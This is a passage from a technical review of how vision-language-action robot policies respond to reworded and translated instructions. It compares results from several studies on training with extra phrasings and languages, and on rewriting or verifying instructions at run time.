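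The two cases differ in how much the policy still had to learn. π0.5 with an untouched backbone did poorly even with the training sentences, so tuning the backbone could improve it a lot. The Greek policy already did very well in English with a frozen text tower, so tuning could add little. But tuning could easily degrade the tower's Greek, which it had learned from far more text than the robot data contained.

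The strength of the tuning also matters. Kirouane and colleagues unfroze the attention and feed-forward layers, the normalisation layers and the table of word vectors, all at the same learning rate. They did not try LoRA or a lower rate for the text tower. Their result is good evidence against this tuning method, but gentler tuning might still help.

The policy that lost little performance with English synonyms also used this frozen text encoder, though that test had only one new sentence per task.

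Freezing a text encoder preserves its strengths and weaknesses. SmolVLA and ParaVLA both use frozen text encoders, but SmolVLA had the lowest paraphrase score, while ParaVLA, which uses T5, had one of the highest.

### The backbone's pretraining languages

The languages a backbone has learned affect which translations a policy can follow, but not in a simple way. Chen and colleagues tested eight Qwen policies from the StarVLA community, which develops open code for VLAs and had already fine-tuned the policies on LIBERO's English instructions. The policies differ in their Qwen generation and action head. The OFT and π heads follow the designs of OpenVLA-OFT and the π models, and GR00T, like π, refines random noise into movements. FAST compresses a chunk of movements into a few tokens, which the language model produces one at a time, like words.

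This table shows success rates on LIBERO-Goal in percent, along with two other policies from the same study:

| Policy | English | Chinese | French | Russian | Arabic | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, OFT | 97.5 | 79.5 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, GR00T | 97.0 | 79.5 | 27.5 | 32.5 | 16.5 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, π | 94.5 | 37.0 | 18.0 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, FAST | 91.0 | 71.0 | 7.5 | 11.0 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
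| Qwen3-VL, OFT | 99.0 | 96.0 | 21.0 | 7.5 | 20.0 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-VL, GR00T | 97.5 | 95.5 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 22.5 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-VL, π | 97.0 | 86.5 | 7.0 | 10.0 | 15.5 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-VL, FAST | 87.5 | 55.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 6.5 |
| π0.5 | 94.0 | 16.0 | 9.5 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| Cosmos Policy | 96.5 | 7.5 | 50.0 | 15.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

Qwen's developers trained it on large amounts of English and Chinese. The action head then learns from robot demonstrations which movements go with the backbone's representations of English instructions. If the backbone represents a Chinese instruction in nearly the same way, the action head can produce the same movements without any Chinese robot data. Qwen3-VL with the GR00T head kept about 98% of the success that depends on the instruction when the instructions were translated into Chinese.

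But Qwen models can also answer questions in French, Russian and Arabic, so being able to answer questions in a language isn't enough for a robot policy to follow instructions in it reliably. These languages made up a smaller part of Qwen's training, and the backbone may represent them too differently from English for the action head to recognise the task. The newer Qwen generation scored higher than the older one in Chinese with three of the four action heads, but it didn't score higher in French with any of them.

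In the experiments of Kirouane and colleagues, an English-only policy stayed at the floor with Greek instructions in all three training runs because its action side had never learned to use the text tower's Greek. The tower was frozen, so robot training can't have caused the failure by erasing the language.

Some policies can still make partial use of French and Russian instructions. With Qwen2.5-VL and an OFT or GR00T head, success was 26.0% to 32.5% in these languages, compared with 4.0% to 5.5% without an instruction. If each rate comes from 200 attempts, chance can't explain a difference this large. However, these policies kept only about a quarter of the success that depends on the instruction.

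Cosmos Policy is an exception, keeping 47% of that success in French but only 7% in Russian and none in Chinese or Arabic. It also did much better in French than in the other languages on the remaining suites. On Object, for example, it scored 97.5% in French and 58.5% without an instruction.

French shares an alphabet and some words with English, which may help, but π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT gained almost nothing from this on Goal. A text encoder that had learned some French would explain the pattern better. Chen and colleagues describe Cosmos Policy's training data as centred on English and don't name its text encoder, so the cause is still uncertain.

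### Action heads

The action head can greatly change the result, even with the same backbone. In Chinese, Qwen2.5-VL scored 79.5% on Goal with the GR00T head and 37.0% with the π head. Chen and colleagues conclude that GR00T and π heads handle other languages best, because they can adapt to shifted representations. The table supports this for GR00T but not for π. The simple OFT head did as well as GR00T in Chinese with both backbones, and π did worst of all with Qwen2.5-VL.

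FAST has a more general problem. Its losses were the largest on average in French, Russian and Arabic, but it also did badly with no instruction at all. The difference is clearest on Spatial, where the other heads can often complete the task from the scene. These are the success rates in percent:

| Action head | Qwen2.5-VL, English | Qwen2.5-VL, no instruction | Qwen3-VL, English | Qwen3-VL, no instruction |
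|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFT | 91.5 | 66.5 | 92.5 | 34.0 |
| GR00T | 95.5 | 62.5 | 94.0 | 64.5 |
| π | 88.0 | 52.5 | 93.0 | 41.0 |
| FAST | 86.5 | 2.0 | 89.0 | 12.5 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that FAST loses some of the meaning the backbone extracts from the instruction, but this can't explain the collapse with an empty instruction, which has no meaning to lose. A more likely reason is that the language model has to produce the movement tokens itself, as a continuation of the text it has received. Unusual text may disturb the first tokens, and each later token depends on the ones before it.

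On SimplerEnv, translating the instructions hurt FAST less than some other action heads. French lowered FAST's average success from 62.5% to 53.1%, and the OFT head's from 41.7% to 16.7%. In Arabic, FAST lost 24.0 points and the π head lost 54.2. A ranking of action heads from LIBERO therefore doesn't hold even in another simulator.

The particular method of turning movements into tokens may also be a cause. *FASTer* (2025) replaced the FAST tokenizer with a new one and tested several backbones on standard LIBERO. InternVL3.5-2B had the lowest average success rate with FAST (79.4%) and the highest with the new tokenizer (96.7%), so the ranking of backbones depended on the tokenizer. Repeating the tests without an instruction and with translated instructions would show whether the new tokenizer also prevents the collapse on Spatial.

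## Training on more phrasings and more languages

Training on more sentences, in English or another language, can help a policy that has learned each task from a single sentence. This usually works well for the added sentences. The gains are smaller for sentences the policy still hasn't seen, and several studies don't test the policy on unseen sentences.

### Relabelling demonstrations

Recording a new demonstration takes a person and a robot, while a language model can write a new sentence in seconds. Developers can therefore keep the recorded images and movements and attach more instructions to them, which is known as relabelling. If *W* with index *k* is a set of wordings for task *k*, the training loss becomes

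$$L_{\text{aug}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}_{w \sim W_k}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_k}\Big[\sum_t \ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_t, w),\, a_t\big)\Big]$$

This loss differs from the ordinary one only in that the wording *w* is drawn at random from the set. If the set contains both "turn on the stove" and "switch on the hob", a policy that responds correctly only to the first has a higher loss than one that responds correctly to both. But the loss doesn't depend on any sentence outside the set, so a policy could memorise twenty labels for a task just as it memorised one. Adding enough variety is meant to make learning what the sentences have in common easier than memorising them.

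Training on more phrasings predates most VLAs. Watts and Cui mention two earlier methods, DIAL (2023) and SPRINT (2024), which expanded the training vocabulary by using vision-language or language models to write new instructions for existing recordings.

Watts and Cui also measured how relabelling affected π0, using a copy that Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned on the Bridge recordings in *From Intention to Execution*. Watts and Cui report that the added rephrasings improved its success on naturally phrased requests by a relative 20%. They don't give the underlying success rates, but the relabelled policy succeeded in 23% to 26% of attempts with natural phrasings, so the gain must be about 4 percentage points. Single-word edits could still change the relabelled policy's result by up to 61 points.

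Relabelling may have had so little effect partly because seven of the twelve test tasks involve a noun that never occurs in the Bridge instructions. Rephrasing "put the carrot on the plate" can teach a policy other ways people ask for a carrot, but it gives the policy no practice with missing nouns such as "keyboard".

### More tasks or more phrasings?

Kim and colleagues' results for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Para suggest that training on more tasks does not make a policy less sensitive to wording, even though more tasks bring more sentences. The copy trained on all forty LIBERO tasks did slightly worse (63.7%) than the copy trained only on the ten Goal tasks (64.7%), including on paraphrases with new object names. Each of the thirty extra tasks came with one sentence, and the sentences that mention the stove all call it "the stove". Adding more tasks like these does not teach a policy to connect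 "stove" with "range".

Fang and colleagues found that two versions of π0 succeeded less often when instructions used less common verbs. One version started from the published π0, which had broad robot pretraining. The other started from π0's backbone, PaliGemma, and its only robot training data came from Bridge. Success fell from 47.6% to 38.5% for the first version and from 68.1% to 58.0% for the second.

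Fang and colleagues also recorded how often the gripper came close to the correct object, whether or not it completed the task. New verbs lowered this rate from 99.0% to 88.9% for the version trained on many more robot tasks, but only from 100% to 99.3% for the other version. The broader training therefore didn't make the policy more robust to new verbs, although this test didn't measure the effect of new names for objects.

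### Paraphrases from a different source

If the same language model writes both the training and the test paraphrases, a high score may only mean that the policy has learned that model's typical phrasing. *CoBoVLA* (Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal, 2026) used training paraphrases written by Claude Sonnet and tested on LIBERO-Para, which Gemini wrote. It also removed the 74 training sentences that exactly matched a test sentence.

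Researchers fine-tuned SmolVLA with low-rank adaptation on the LIBERO-Goal demonstrations, replacing the instruction with a paraphrase 80% of the time. On 200 paraphrases from LIBERO-Para, success rose from 8% to 36.5%. The gain varied widely by task. Success at turning on the stove rose from 4 to 18 out of 20 attempts, while success at putting the cream cheese in the bowl rose only from 0 to 2.

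After extra training with paraphrases, SmolVLA succeeded in 67 of 100 attempts with canonical instructions, down from 83. Learning many phrasings may have made the policy worse at following the original one, but the extra training could also have damaged it in some other way. Giving SmolVLA the same amount of extra training without paraphrases would distinguish between the two explanations.

Arora and colleagues asked Claude for synonyms, polite requests, questions, hints and statements of need, which are also the main categories in LIBERO-Para, so the result is better evidence about unseen sentences than about unseen kinds of sentence. Even with this overlap, SmolVLA failed on almost two thirds of the new paraphrases.

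Results can look much better when researchers write their own test paraphrases. Arora and colleagues report that *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) removed nearly all of OpenVLA's performance loss from rewording by fine-tuning it on paraphrases. But that study used its own test sentences and LIBERO-Spatial, where many policies can complete most tasks without an instruction.

Arora and colleagues' paraphrases helped much more when they used them to train a new policy, CoBoVLA. Its text encoder turns an instruction into six codes, each from a list of 32. A planner combines these codes with the camera images and chooses a series of movement segments, which a third network carries out. Only the text encoder receives the words, so the rest of the policy treats two sentences with the same codes identically. Training pushes all paraphrases of an instruction towards the same codes.

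CoBoVLA succeeded on 78.5% of the 200 paraphrases and on 81.1% of the full suite, compared with 91.4% for canonical instructions. The encoder produced the right codes for 84.5% of the paraphrases. CoBoVLA succeeded on 91.0% of these and 27.2% of the rest. New names still caused errors. When "sideboard" replaced "cabinet" in "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", the encoder mistook 32 of 34 sentences for "put the bowl on the plate".

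The codes explain only part of the difference between 36.5% and 78.5%. SmolVLA could learn only from sentences paired with a demonstration, about 1,100 paraphrases for the ten Goal tasks. CoBoVLA's encoder learns from text alone, so it could use nearly all of the 27,000 sentences that Claude wrote, including paraphrases of 191 invented instructions that have no demonstrations. CoBoVLA also practised in the simulator during training. When Arora and colleagues replaced the codes with the continuous vectors that the encoder derives them from, success on the 200 paraphrases fell from 77% to 65.5%. That is still far above SmolVLA's result, so most of the advantage must come from something else, perhaps the larger amount of text.

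A policy can also reach this level without paraphrase training. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested several policies on LIBERO-Para after ordinary training on LIBERO, and they scored between 51.2% and 82.2%. The best, UnifoLM-VLA-0, scored slightly higher than CoBoVLA, although the two tests may differ in their details.

### Teaching a policy Greek

The same method can add a language. Kirouane and colleagues had a language model write one Greek version of each English training instruction. At each training step, they picked one of the two versions at random, so the policy trained equally on both languages. For comparison, they trained other policies only on English or only on Greek. All the policies used the same frozen multilingual text tower, and each type was trained three times with different random seeds.

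These are the success rates on the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks in percent, with 500 attempts per run. A single number comes from the first run:

| Training language | English instruction | Greek instruction | Greek instruction for another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98.2 | 9.0, 9.2, 9.2 | 7.6 |
| Greek | 10.0 | 20.4, 66.6, 23.8 | 2.2, 3.6, 8.4 |
| Both | 96.4, 95.6, 96.6 | 48.6, 80.2, 55.2 | 4.4, 2.2, 0.8 |

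With bilingual training, the average success rate in Greek was 61.3%, while the English-only policy's rate stayed at the minimum. Tests with wrong instructions show that this success depended on the words in the instruction, whereas on LIBERO-10 wrong instructions hardly affected success.

The first run also suggested that English demonstrations help a policy learn Greek, because the bilingual policy scored 28 points higher than the Greek-only one. Kirouane and colleagues withdrew this conclusion after the other two runs, since the best Greek-only run outscored two of the three bilingual runs.

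They then repeated the experiment on ninety tasks in twenty scenes, with 1,800 attempts per condition in each run. The bilingual policy succeeded in 62.5% of attempts in English, 27.4% in Greek and 20.5% with the wrong Greek instruction. The correct Greek instruction added 6.9 points, or 16% of what the English instruction added, compared with about 63% on the ten tasks. The decline may be partly because each policy trained for 2,000 steps in both experiments, so each sentence got about a ninth as much practice with ninety tasks.

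On the ninety tasks, the correct Greek instruction added 7.1, 6.8 and 6.7 points over the wrong one in the three bilingual runs, and −0.3, 0.7 and 2.7 points in the three Greek-only runs. This makes it plausible again that English demonstrations help, but the evidence is not strong. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in 2 of them one group has the three highest values. A complete separation like this would therefore happen by chance 10% of the time, which is the lowest probability this comparison can give with three runs per group.

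Learning Greek from video captions before robot training seems to hurt performance. A policy that started from a model trained to generate robot videos from Greek and English captions reached 79.2% success in English and 13.6% in Greek. This was a single run, so bad luck could partly explain the Greek figure, but English results otherwise varied by only about one point between runs. Developers can't use the training loss to choose the best policy. Across six policies, the loss differed by 1.4% while success in Greek ranged from 9.2% to 66.6%.

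The only evidence from real robots is indirect. Kirouane and colleagues translated the instructions for 57,639 episodes of DROID, a collection of real robot recordings, into Greek and trained a policy on both languages. They had no robot arm to test it on, so they measured how well it predicted the recorded movements in episodes with instructions it hadn't seen. A correct English instruction reduced its prediction error by 2.28% compared with an unrelated one, and a correct Greek instruction reduced it by 0.03%. The policy had completed only 5% of the planned training, so it may not have learned Greek yet.

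### New wordings in Greek and English

The Greek scores above come from the exact sentences that the policies saw in training. To test new ones, Kirouane and colleagues used their second, independent Greek translation and two sets of reworded English instructions. One set changes only the sentence structure, and the other is the set with synonyms for object names. These are the losses in percentage points, compared with the training sentences:

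| Training | New wording | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence per language | English, new structure | 2.8 | 6.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| One sentence per language | English, new names | 2.6 | 2.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| One sentence per language | Greek, new translation | 30.8 | 24.8 | 14.4 | 23.3 |
| Seven Greek sentences per task | Greek, new translation | 12.4 | 11.2 | 13.4 | 12.3 |

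The policy was trained on only one English sentence per task but handled new English wordings well, so the robot data does not always have to include many phrasings. The frozen text tower probably already encodes different English wordings of a request similarly enough, but it does this less well for Greek.

Training on seven Greek sentences per task instead of one roughly halved the average drop in success when policies were given a new translation. The drop also varied less between runs, by 2.2 points instead of 16.4. Relative to their scores on the training sentences, policies trained on seven sentences lost 16% to 24% of their successes, compared with 26% to 63% for policies trained on one. This is the study's clearest evidence that training on more phrasings helps policies follow unseen ones. However, success with the original English instructions fell slightly in one comparison, by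 3.6 points.

Training on more phrasings may not raise the success rate itself. In the first runs, success with the new translation was 39.6% after training on seven sentences and 17.8% after training on one. With three runs each, the ranges were 39.6% to 71.4% and 17.8% to 55.4%. Because these ranges overlap, Kirouane and colleagues withdrew the claim that variety raises the success rate and kept only the claim that it reduces the loss in success.

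They withdrew three further conclusions. The first was that success falls steadily as sentences become less similar to the training translations, but in one run the policy scored 42.6% on mildly reworded Greek and 78.6% on sentences structured very differently. The second was that paraphrases from the model that wrote the training sentences are a much easier test than an independent translation. But over three runs, two sets of such paraphrases lowered success by 23.8 and 23.5 points, and the independent translation lowered it by 23.3. The policies therefore seem to struggle with any unfamiliar Greek, not only with another translator's style.

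The last was a general rule that developers should never change the text tower. The researchers had proposed it to explain three failed experiments, then found that the tower had been frozen in two of them. Three runs still supported the finding that unfreezing the tower does harm.

On the ninety tasks, the new translation lowered performance by only 1.6 points. The Greek instruction had added only 6.9 points, so the small drop isn't evidence that more tasks made the policy better at handling new wordings. The policy lost about 23% of that gain, compared with about 40% on the ten tasks, but such a small difference in points is hard to measure reliably.

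All the Greek in these experiments came from language models. Greek speakers may phrase requests in ways that neither model would, so the loss with real users could be larger.

### Learning from translated questions

Chen and colleagues tried to improve a policy's performance in four languages at once with data that doesn't come from robots. They took 50,000 question-answer pairs about photographs and translated the questions into Chinese, French, Russian and Arabic. One policy learned from these questions first and then from LIBERO demonstrations. Another learned from both together, which is called co-training. Both did better than the original policy in other languages, and co-training did better than training in sequence. However, both did worse on average in English and Chinese.

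The alignment term that Chen and colleagues then added to the loss works on these translated questions. For question *i* in language *j*, they average the vectors in a middle layer to get a single vector *h*. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these vectors differ most. If the columns of *U* are these directions, the full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{VLM}} + L_{\text{VLA}} + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(1 - \cos\big(U^{\top}h_{i,j},\; U^{\top}h_{i,\text{en}}\big)\Big)$$

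The first part is the loss for answering questions and the second is the loss for robot movements. The third is zero when the vectors for a translation and its English original point the same way after being projected onto the selected directions. Differences outside those directions don't add to the loss, so the backbone can keep other information about each language. Chen and colleagues use 128 directions, recalculate them every 1,000 steps and set *λ* to 0.01.

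They applied this to the policy that combines Qwen3-VL with a GR00T action head. These are the success rates in percent:

| Policy | Suites | English | Chinese | French | Russian | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Goal | 97.5 | 95.5 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 22.5 |
| Co-training and alignment | Goal | 97.0 | 95.5 | 77.5 | 80.0 | 92.0 |
| The same, aligning all directions | Goal | 93.5 | 93.5 | 79.5 | 69.0 | 87.5 |
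| Original | All four | 95.3 | 89.1 | 62.3 | 56.5 | 59.3 |
| Co-training and alignment | All four | 95.3 | 90.6 | 89.5 | 85.5 | 90.8 |
| The same, aligning all directions | All four | 92.1 | 87.9 | 90.1 | 82.3 | 89.4 |

On Goal, success in French, Russian and Arabic rose by 67 to 70 points without a meaningful loss in English. These gains are too large to come from a lucky random seed, even if results in these languages vary as much between seeds as in Greek. They reflect both the translated questions and the alignment term, and Chen and colleagues report that adding the alignment term improved on co-training alone. It is less certain that selecting 128 directions helps, because doing so improved results in Russian but slightly hurt them in French.

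The paper describes its multilingual training data in two different ways, which makes it harder to tell what the policy learned about new sentences. The main text mentions only translated questions about photographs. If the main text is right, the policy applied what it learned from those questions to robot commands it had never seen in those languages, which would be impressive. But the appendix describes the data as multilingual versions of the benchmarks' own instructions. In that case, the policy may have trained on the test sentences, and the table would show only that it can learn them. Google's translation service translated both the questions and the test commands, so it would also be useful to test the policy on commands from a second translator.

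The improvement doesn't contradict Kirouane and colleagues' finding that unfreezing their text tower was harmful, because they trained the tower only on robot demonstrations with a few short instructions. Chen and colleagues' method also keeps training the backbone on thousands of varied questions, which may protect its knowledge of the languages while it adapts to the robot.

### A German model

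In *ALLMAN*, Scherer and colleagues built a policy on a German backbone, LeoLM, which is a version of Llama 2 with extra training on German text. They taught it to process images using a German translation of about 198 million tokens of questions and answers, then trained it on German translations of the instructions in Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot recordings. This took 17,545 GPU hours, and they ran out of time and resources after 18 passes through the data, compared with 27 for OpenVLA. The unfinished model predicted 75% of the action tokens correctly in training, compared with 95% for OpenVLA, and it did worse on LIBERO than an alternative that needed less computing.

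Fine-tuning the ordinary, English-based OpenVLA on LIBERO with German instructions raised its success in German from 1% to 72%, close to the 76.5% it reached in English. German made up 0.17% of Llama 2's training data, and the translated LIBERO instructions contain 714 tokens. A policy can apparently learn to follow a few dozen German instructions even if its language model was trained on little German.

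The 72% also overstates how well the policy understood those sentences. Scherer and colleagues found that success dropped with a wrong instruction or none, but stayed much higher than they expected, and they suspect that the policy relied too heavily on the images. Stopping early explains part of AllmAN's poor result, so we can't tell from this comparison whether a German backbone would handle unseen German wordings better.

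### Training only on selected steps

Dong and colleagues asked whether a policy needs whole demonstrations to learn a new language. They used their gradient ratio to pick out the half of the time steps that are most sensitive to language, then fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT with Chinese instructions on only those steps. The table shows success rates in Chinese in percent:

| Steps used for fine-tuning | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Published average |
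|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 76.0 | 9.8 | 65.0 | 51.7 |
| All | 94.0 | 97.8 | 76.4 | 74.0 | 86.8 |
| Selected half | 92.6 | 96.0 | 72.0 | 81.2 | 85.5 |
| Random half | 88.8 | 90.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 44.9 |

Training on the selected half of the steps worked about as well as training on all of them. The published average for full fine-tuning is 86.8%, but its four scores average 85.6%, so the difference is smaller than the published one. The policy trained on the selected steps scored 4.4 points lower on Goal and 7.2 points higher on Long.

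The comparison with random steps is less convincing. Random selection scored exactly zero on Goal and Long, even though the floor on Goal is about 10% and OpenVLA-OFT scored 65.0% on Long before it had learned any Chinese. These zeros suggest that something went wrong in those two training runs, not merely that the policy missed the important steps. On Spatial and Object, where random selection worked, the selected steps were only 3.8 and 5.2 points better.

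The experiment measures how little training a policy needs to learn a fixed set of Chinese sentences. Dong and colleagues don't describe a test with other Chinese wordings. Such a test would be particularly useful because training on fewer steps could make a policy either more attentive to the instruction or more dependent on its exact words.

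## Rewriting, translating or correcting the instruction at run time

Training on more sentences takes time, computing power and access to the policy's weights. Another approach, which needs no retraining, is to reword the instruction, translate it, or correct the policy's internal representation while the robot works. Rewording English instructions has gained about 5 percentage points in the test with the most phrasings. For other languages, the obvious remedy is to translate the instruction into English first, but hardly anyone has measured how well that works.

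### Searching for the best wording

Watts and Cui first estimated the most that rewording could achieve. They used π0 and the twelve simulated Bridge tasks on which they had tested people's own phrases. For each task, a vision-language model wrote 16 phrasings, the researchers ran each one in simulation, and the model used the results to write 16 more. After three rounds, they kept the most successful phrasing. Picking the best of 48 results favours lucky ones, so they chose the phrasing using 18 layouts of the objects and tested it again on six others, where its gain was just as large.

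π0 originally did 21 points worse on the seven tasks with a noun missing from the Bridge training instructions than on the five familiar ones. With the best phrasings, the gap was only 3 points. π0 can therefore carry out many of the unfamiliar tasks, and much of its apparent failure to generalise comes from the wording. But Watts and Cui sorted these tasks by vocabulary, so the result may not apply to tasks that are unfamiliar in other ways. For π0.5 on LIBERO, the best phrasings shrank the gap between tasks inside and outside its fine-tuning data only from 45 points to 33.

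The search is impractical as a remedy because it takes 1,728 attempts per task, at 36 per phrasing, in a simulator that can check whether the robot succeeded.

### Rewriting by rule

Watts and Cui therefore looked for general rules that also work on new tasks. They collected 5,453 phrasings and scored each one. For eight tasks, the score is the success rate in simulation. Another 208 tasks exist only as recordings, so the score is how closely the policy's gripper commands match the recorded ones. This substitute is rough, with a correlation of 0.54 with success on tasks that have both scores. (The paper also gives the total as 228 tasks, which is twelve too many, but it states that the twelve test tasks contributed no evidence.)

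The language model Claude then distilled the scored phrasings into 10 to 20 rules, which covered many of the single-word changes that had raised or lowered success. One rule is never to change "plate" to "dish", and another is to replace "onto" with "on".

When a new instruction arrives, one model interprets it using the camera image, and a second rewrites it according to the rules. This happens once, before the robot moves, and takes about 12.5 seconds with Claude as the rewriter, 19.5 with Gemini and 4 with Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model that runs locally.

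The published gains of 16% to 27% are relative to a success rate of about 25%, so they amount to only 4 to 6.5 percentage points. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over the three rewriters. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the relative gains.

| Phrasing | Unchanged | Rewritten without rules | Rewritten with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoluted, written by a model | 24.5 | 24.3 | about 31 |
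| Written by people | 23.0 | about 26 | about 28 |
| Natural, written by a model | 26.0 | 28.8 | about 31 |

The rules account for the whole gain from rewriting convoluted instructions, but more than half of the gain for natural ones comes from having a model rewrite the sentence, even without rules. Rewriting without rules lowered success with the canonical instructions from 36.1% to 30.5%, although this comparison covers only twelve sentences.

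The gains are statistically significant, but the test treats phrases as independent even though they belong to only twelve tasks, so it gives better evidence about new phrasings of these tasks than about new tasks. Watts and Cui compared three kinds of rulebook, each based on different evidence. The table shows results for the kind that did best on most of the test phrases, which probably overstates the benefit slightly.

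Rewriting instructions using rules raised π0.5's success rate from 93.6% to 97.8% on ten tasks from the fine-tuning data, eliminating about two thirds of the failures. Rewriting without rules did not improve success on those tasks. The rules made no measurable difference on ten tasks outside the fine-tuning data, whereas for π0 they helped most on tasks with unfamiliar nouns.

Much of the gain for π0.5 came from restoring the names used in training, for example by changing "burner" to "stove". *Harness Compilation* went further and replaced the whole sentence with the most similar training instruction. That works only if the user wants one of the trained tasks, whereas rewriting rules can also be applied to new tasks.

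### Choosing again at every step

A system that rewrites the instruction only once has to commit to a phrasing before anyone knows how the policy will respond. Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* with CoVer, which chooses among several phrasings at every step.

Before the robot moves, a vision-language model writes eight rephrasings of the instruction, which takes about 11 seconds. At each step, the policy produces five possible action chunks for each rephrasing, or 40 in total. A separate network, the verifier, scores how well each chunk fits the camera image and the user's original instruction. The researchers trained the verifier on Bridge recordings to pick out the recorded movement that matches each image and instruction from the others in the same training batch.

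If *s* with indices *k* and *j* is the score of chunk *j* for rephrasing *k*, CoVer chooses

$$k^* = \arg\max_k \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} s_{k,j}, \qquad j^* = \arg\max_j s_{k^*,j}$$

It first picks the rephrasing with the best average score, then the best of that rephrasing's five chunks. A phrasing that consistently produces suitable movements therefore beats one that does so only once.

Kwok and colleagues tested CoVer on the four standard Bridge tasks and on three scenes with unfamiliar objects and distractors. The instructions came from Embodied Red Teaming, so they were deliberately difficult. These are the success rates in percent:

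| Version of π0 | Standard tasks | Unfamiliar scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.5 | 29.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, one random rephrasing | 42.3 | 28.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, with CoVer | 57.0 | 61.0 |
| Fine-tuned on rephrasings | 44.0 | 48.7 |
| Fine-tuned on rephrasings, with CoVer | 65.5 | 62.0 |

CoVer improved the rephrase-trained policy on all seven tasks. Random rephrasing did not help on average, so the selection matters. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from choosing the phrasing and how much from choosing the action.

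### Why CoVer's results disagree

Watts and Cui ran CoVer on the same rephrase-trained π0 and found that the policy did worse with CoVer than alone. Its success rate fell from 24.5% to 21.6% with convoluted instructions, from 26.0% to 22.8% with natural ones, and from 36.1% to 26.4% with canonical ones.

Kwok and colleagues count an attempt as successful as soon as the robot reaches the goal, even briefly, while Watts and Cui check the scene after 60 steps. A carrot that lands on the plate but rolls off before then would count only under the first standard. When Watts and Cui recalculated their results using that looser standard, all the methods improved by similar amounts and the pair's conclusions did not change.

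Watts and Cui reproduced the published baseline results with the verifier switched off, so a faulty copy of the policy is also unlikely. That check doesn't test the verifier.

The choice of instructions is a more likely reason. Kwok and colleagues used one sentence per task, such as "Arrange the lush green element atop the yellowish-orange element", so their simulated Bridge results come from seven sentences. Watts and Cui used 72 convoluted and 186 natural phrases for twelve tasks. Because one edit can change π0's success so much, results from a single sentence are weak evidence of a method's average benefit. In Kwok and colleagues' results, switching to one random rephrasing lowered the ordinary π0's success at stacking blocks from 17% to 1%.

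The tasks differ too. Without CoVer, the same rephrase-trained policy succeeded in 44% to 49% of attempts in one study and about 25% in the other. A verifier can only choose from the movements the policy proposes, so it can't help when all 40 are bad.

Watts and Cui used a larger set of phrases, so their result is a better guide to ordinary requests, but the method they tested competes with their own. Running both methods on both sets of tasks and instructions would show how much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tests.

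Some evidence from other settings also supports CoVer. In another simulator, PolaRiS, it raised π0.5's success rate across three tasks from 3.8% to 13.1%, with most of the gain coming from one pan-cleaning task. On a real WidowX arm, it beat the rephrase-trained π0 by 30 points on one task and 60 on another.

CoVer also slows the robot down. On a fast consumer graphics card, π0.5 takes 56 milliseconds to compute one action chunk. Computing and checking 32 chunks takes 873 milliseconds, so 40 would take about a second. A rewriter that runs once, before the robot starts, adds no delay after that.

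### Learning to translate into robot commands

Developers can also train the rewriter directly on whether the robot succeeds. In *VLA Grounder*, Shodiev, Kachaev and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a vision-language model as the rewriter. The model proposes several commands for a scene, the frozen policy carries out each one, and the model learns to favour those that succeed. Once trained, it writes one command per attempt.

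Average success across seven types of task rose from 18.3% to 40.0% for π0 and from 24.4% to 63.9% for OpenVLA. But in most of these tasks, the robot must put an object on a board showing a particular symbol, such as a traffic sign or a weather icon. The rewriter can identify the symbol and describe its board in terms the policy can interpret, so it does more than paraphrase. On the colour task, which is closer to an ordinary request, OpenVLA improved from 55.7% to 82.8% while π0 stayed at about 45%.

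Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, trained a model that gives the policy new instructions throughout a task. It also learns when to keep the user's wording. Before each attempt, a second output predicts how much rewriting would help, and the model rewrites only if the prediction exceeds a threshold *q*. The researchers set *q* using separate test cases in which rewriting did harm, so that

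$$P(\text{rewrite} \mid \text{rewriting would do harm}) \le 0.1$$

This guarantee holds only if new situations resemble those test cases.

In 10,000 simulated attempts with π0.5, always rewriting the instruction led to success 70.9% of the time. Keeping the original instruction when the model predicted that rewriting would do harm raised the success rate to 75.0%, or 76.0% with the stricter threshold. With that threshold, the model still rewrote in 9.3% of the harmful cases, down from 38.9%. Since rewriting can hurt a policy that already has a good instruction, the rule-based method might also benefit from such a check.

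Updating the instruction during the task led to a 75.0% success rate, compared with 71.3% for rewriting it once. But these are long tasks with several stages, so a reminder of the current stage could help even if the original wording was fine. The tests also combine new wordings with new camera views and objects, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from handling paraphrases.

### Amplifying the effect of the instruction

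Instead of changing the sentence, Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models*, try to make the policy respond to it more strongly. At each step, the policy makes one prediction with the instruction and one without. The method then increases the difference between them:

$$\tilde s = s(o,\varnothing) + \gamma\,\big(s(o,\ell) - s(o,\varnothing)\big), \qquad \gamma > 1$$

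Here *o* is what the robot observes, *ℓ* is the instruction, ∅ is an empty instruction, and *s* is the policy's score for an action. Watts and Cui describe the method as averaging over paraphrases while the policy computes its actions, but Zhan and colleagues use paraphrases only during training.

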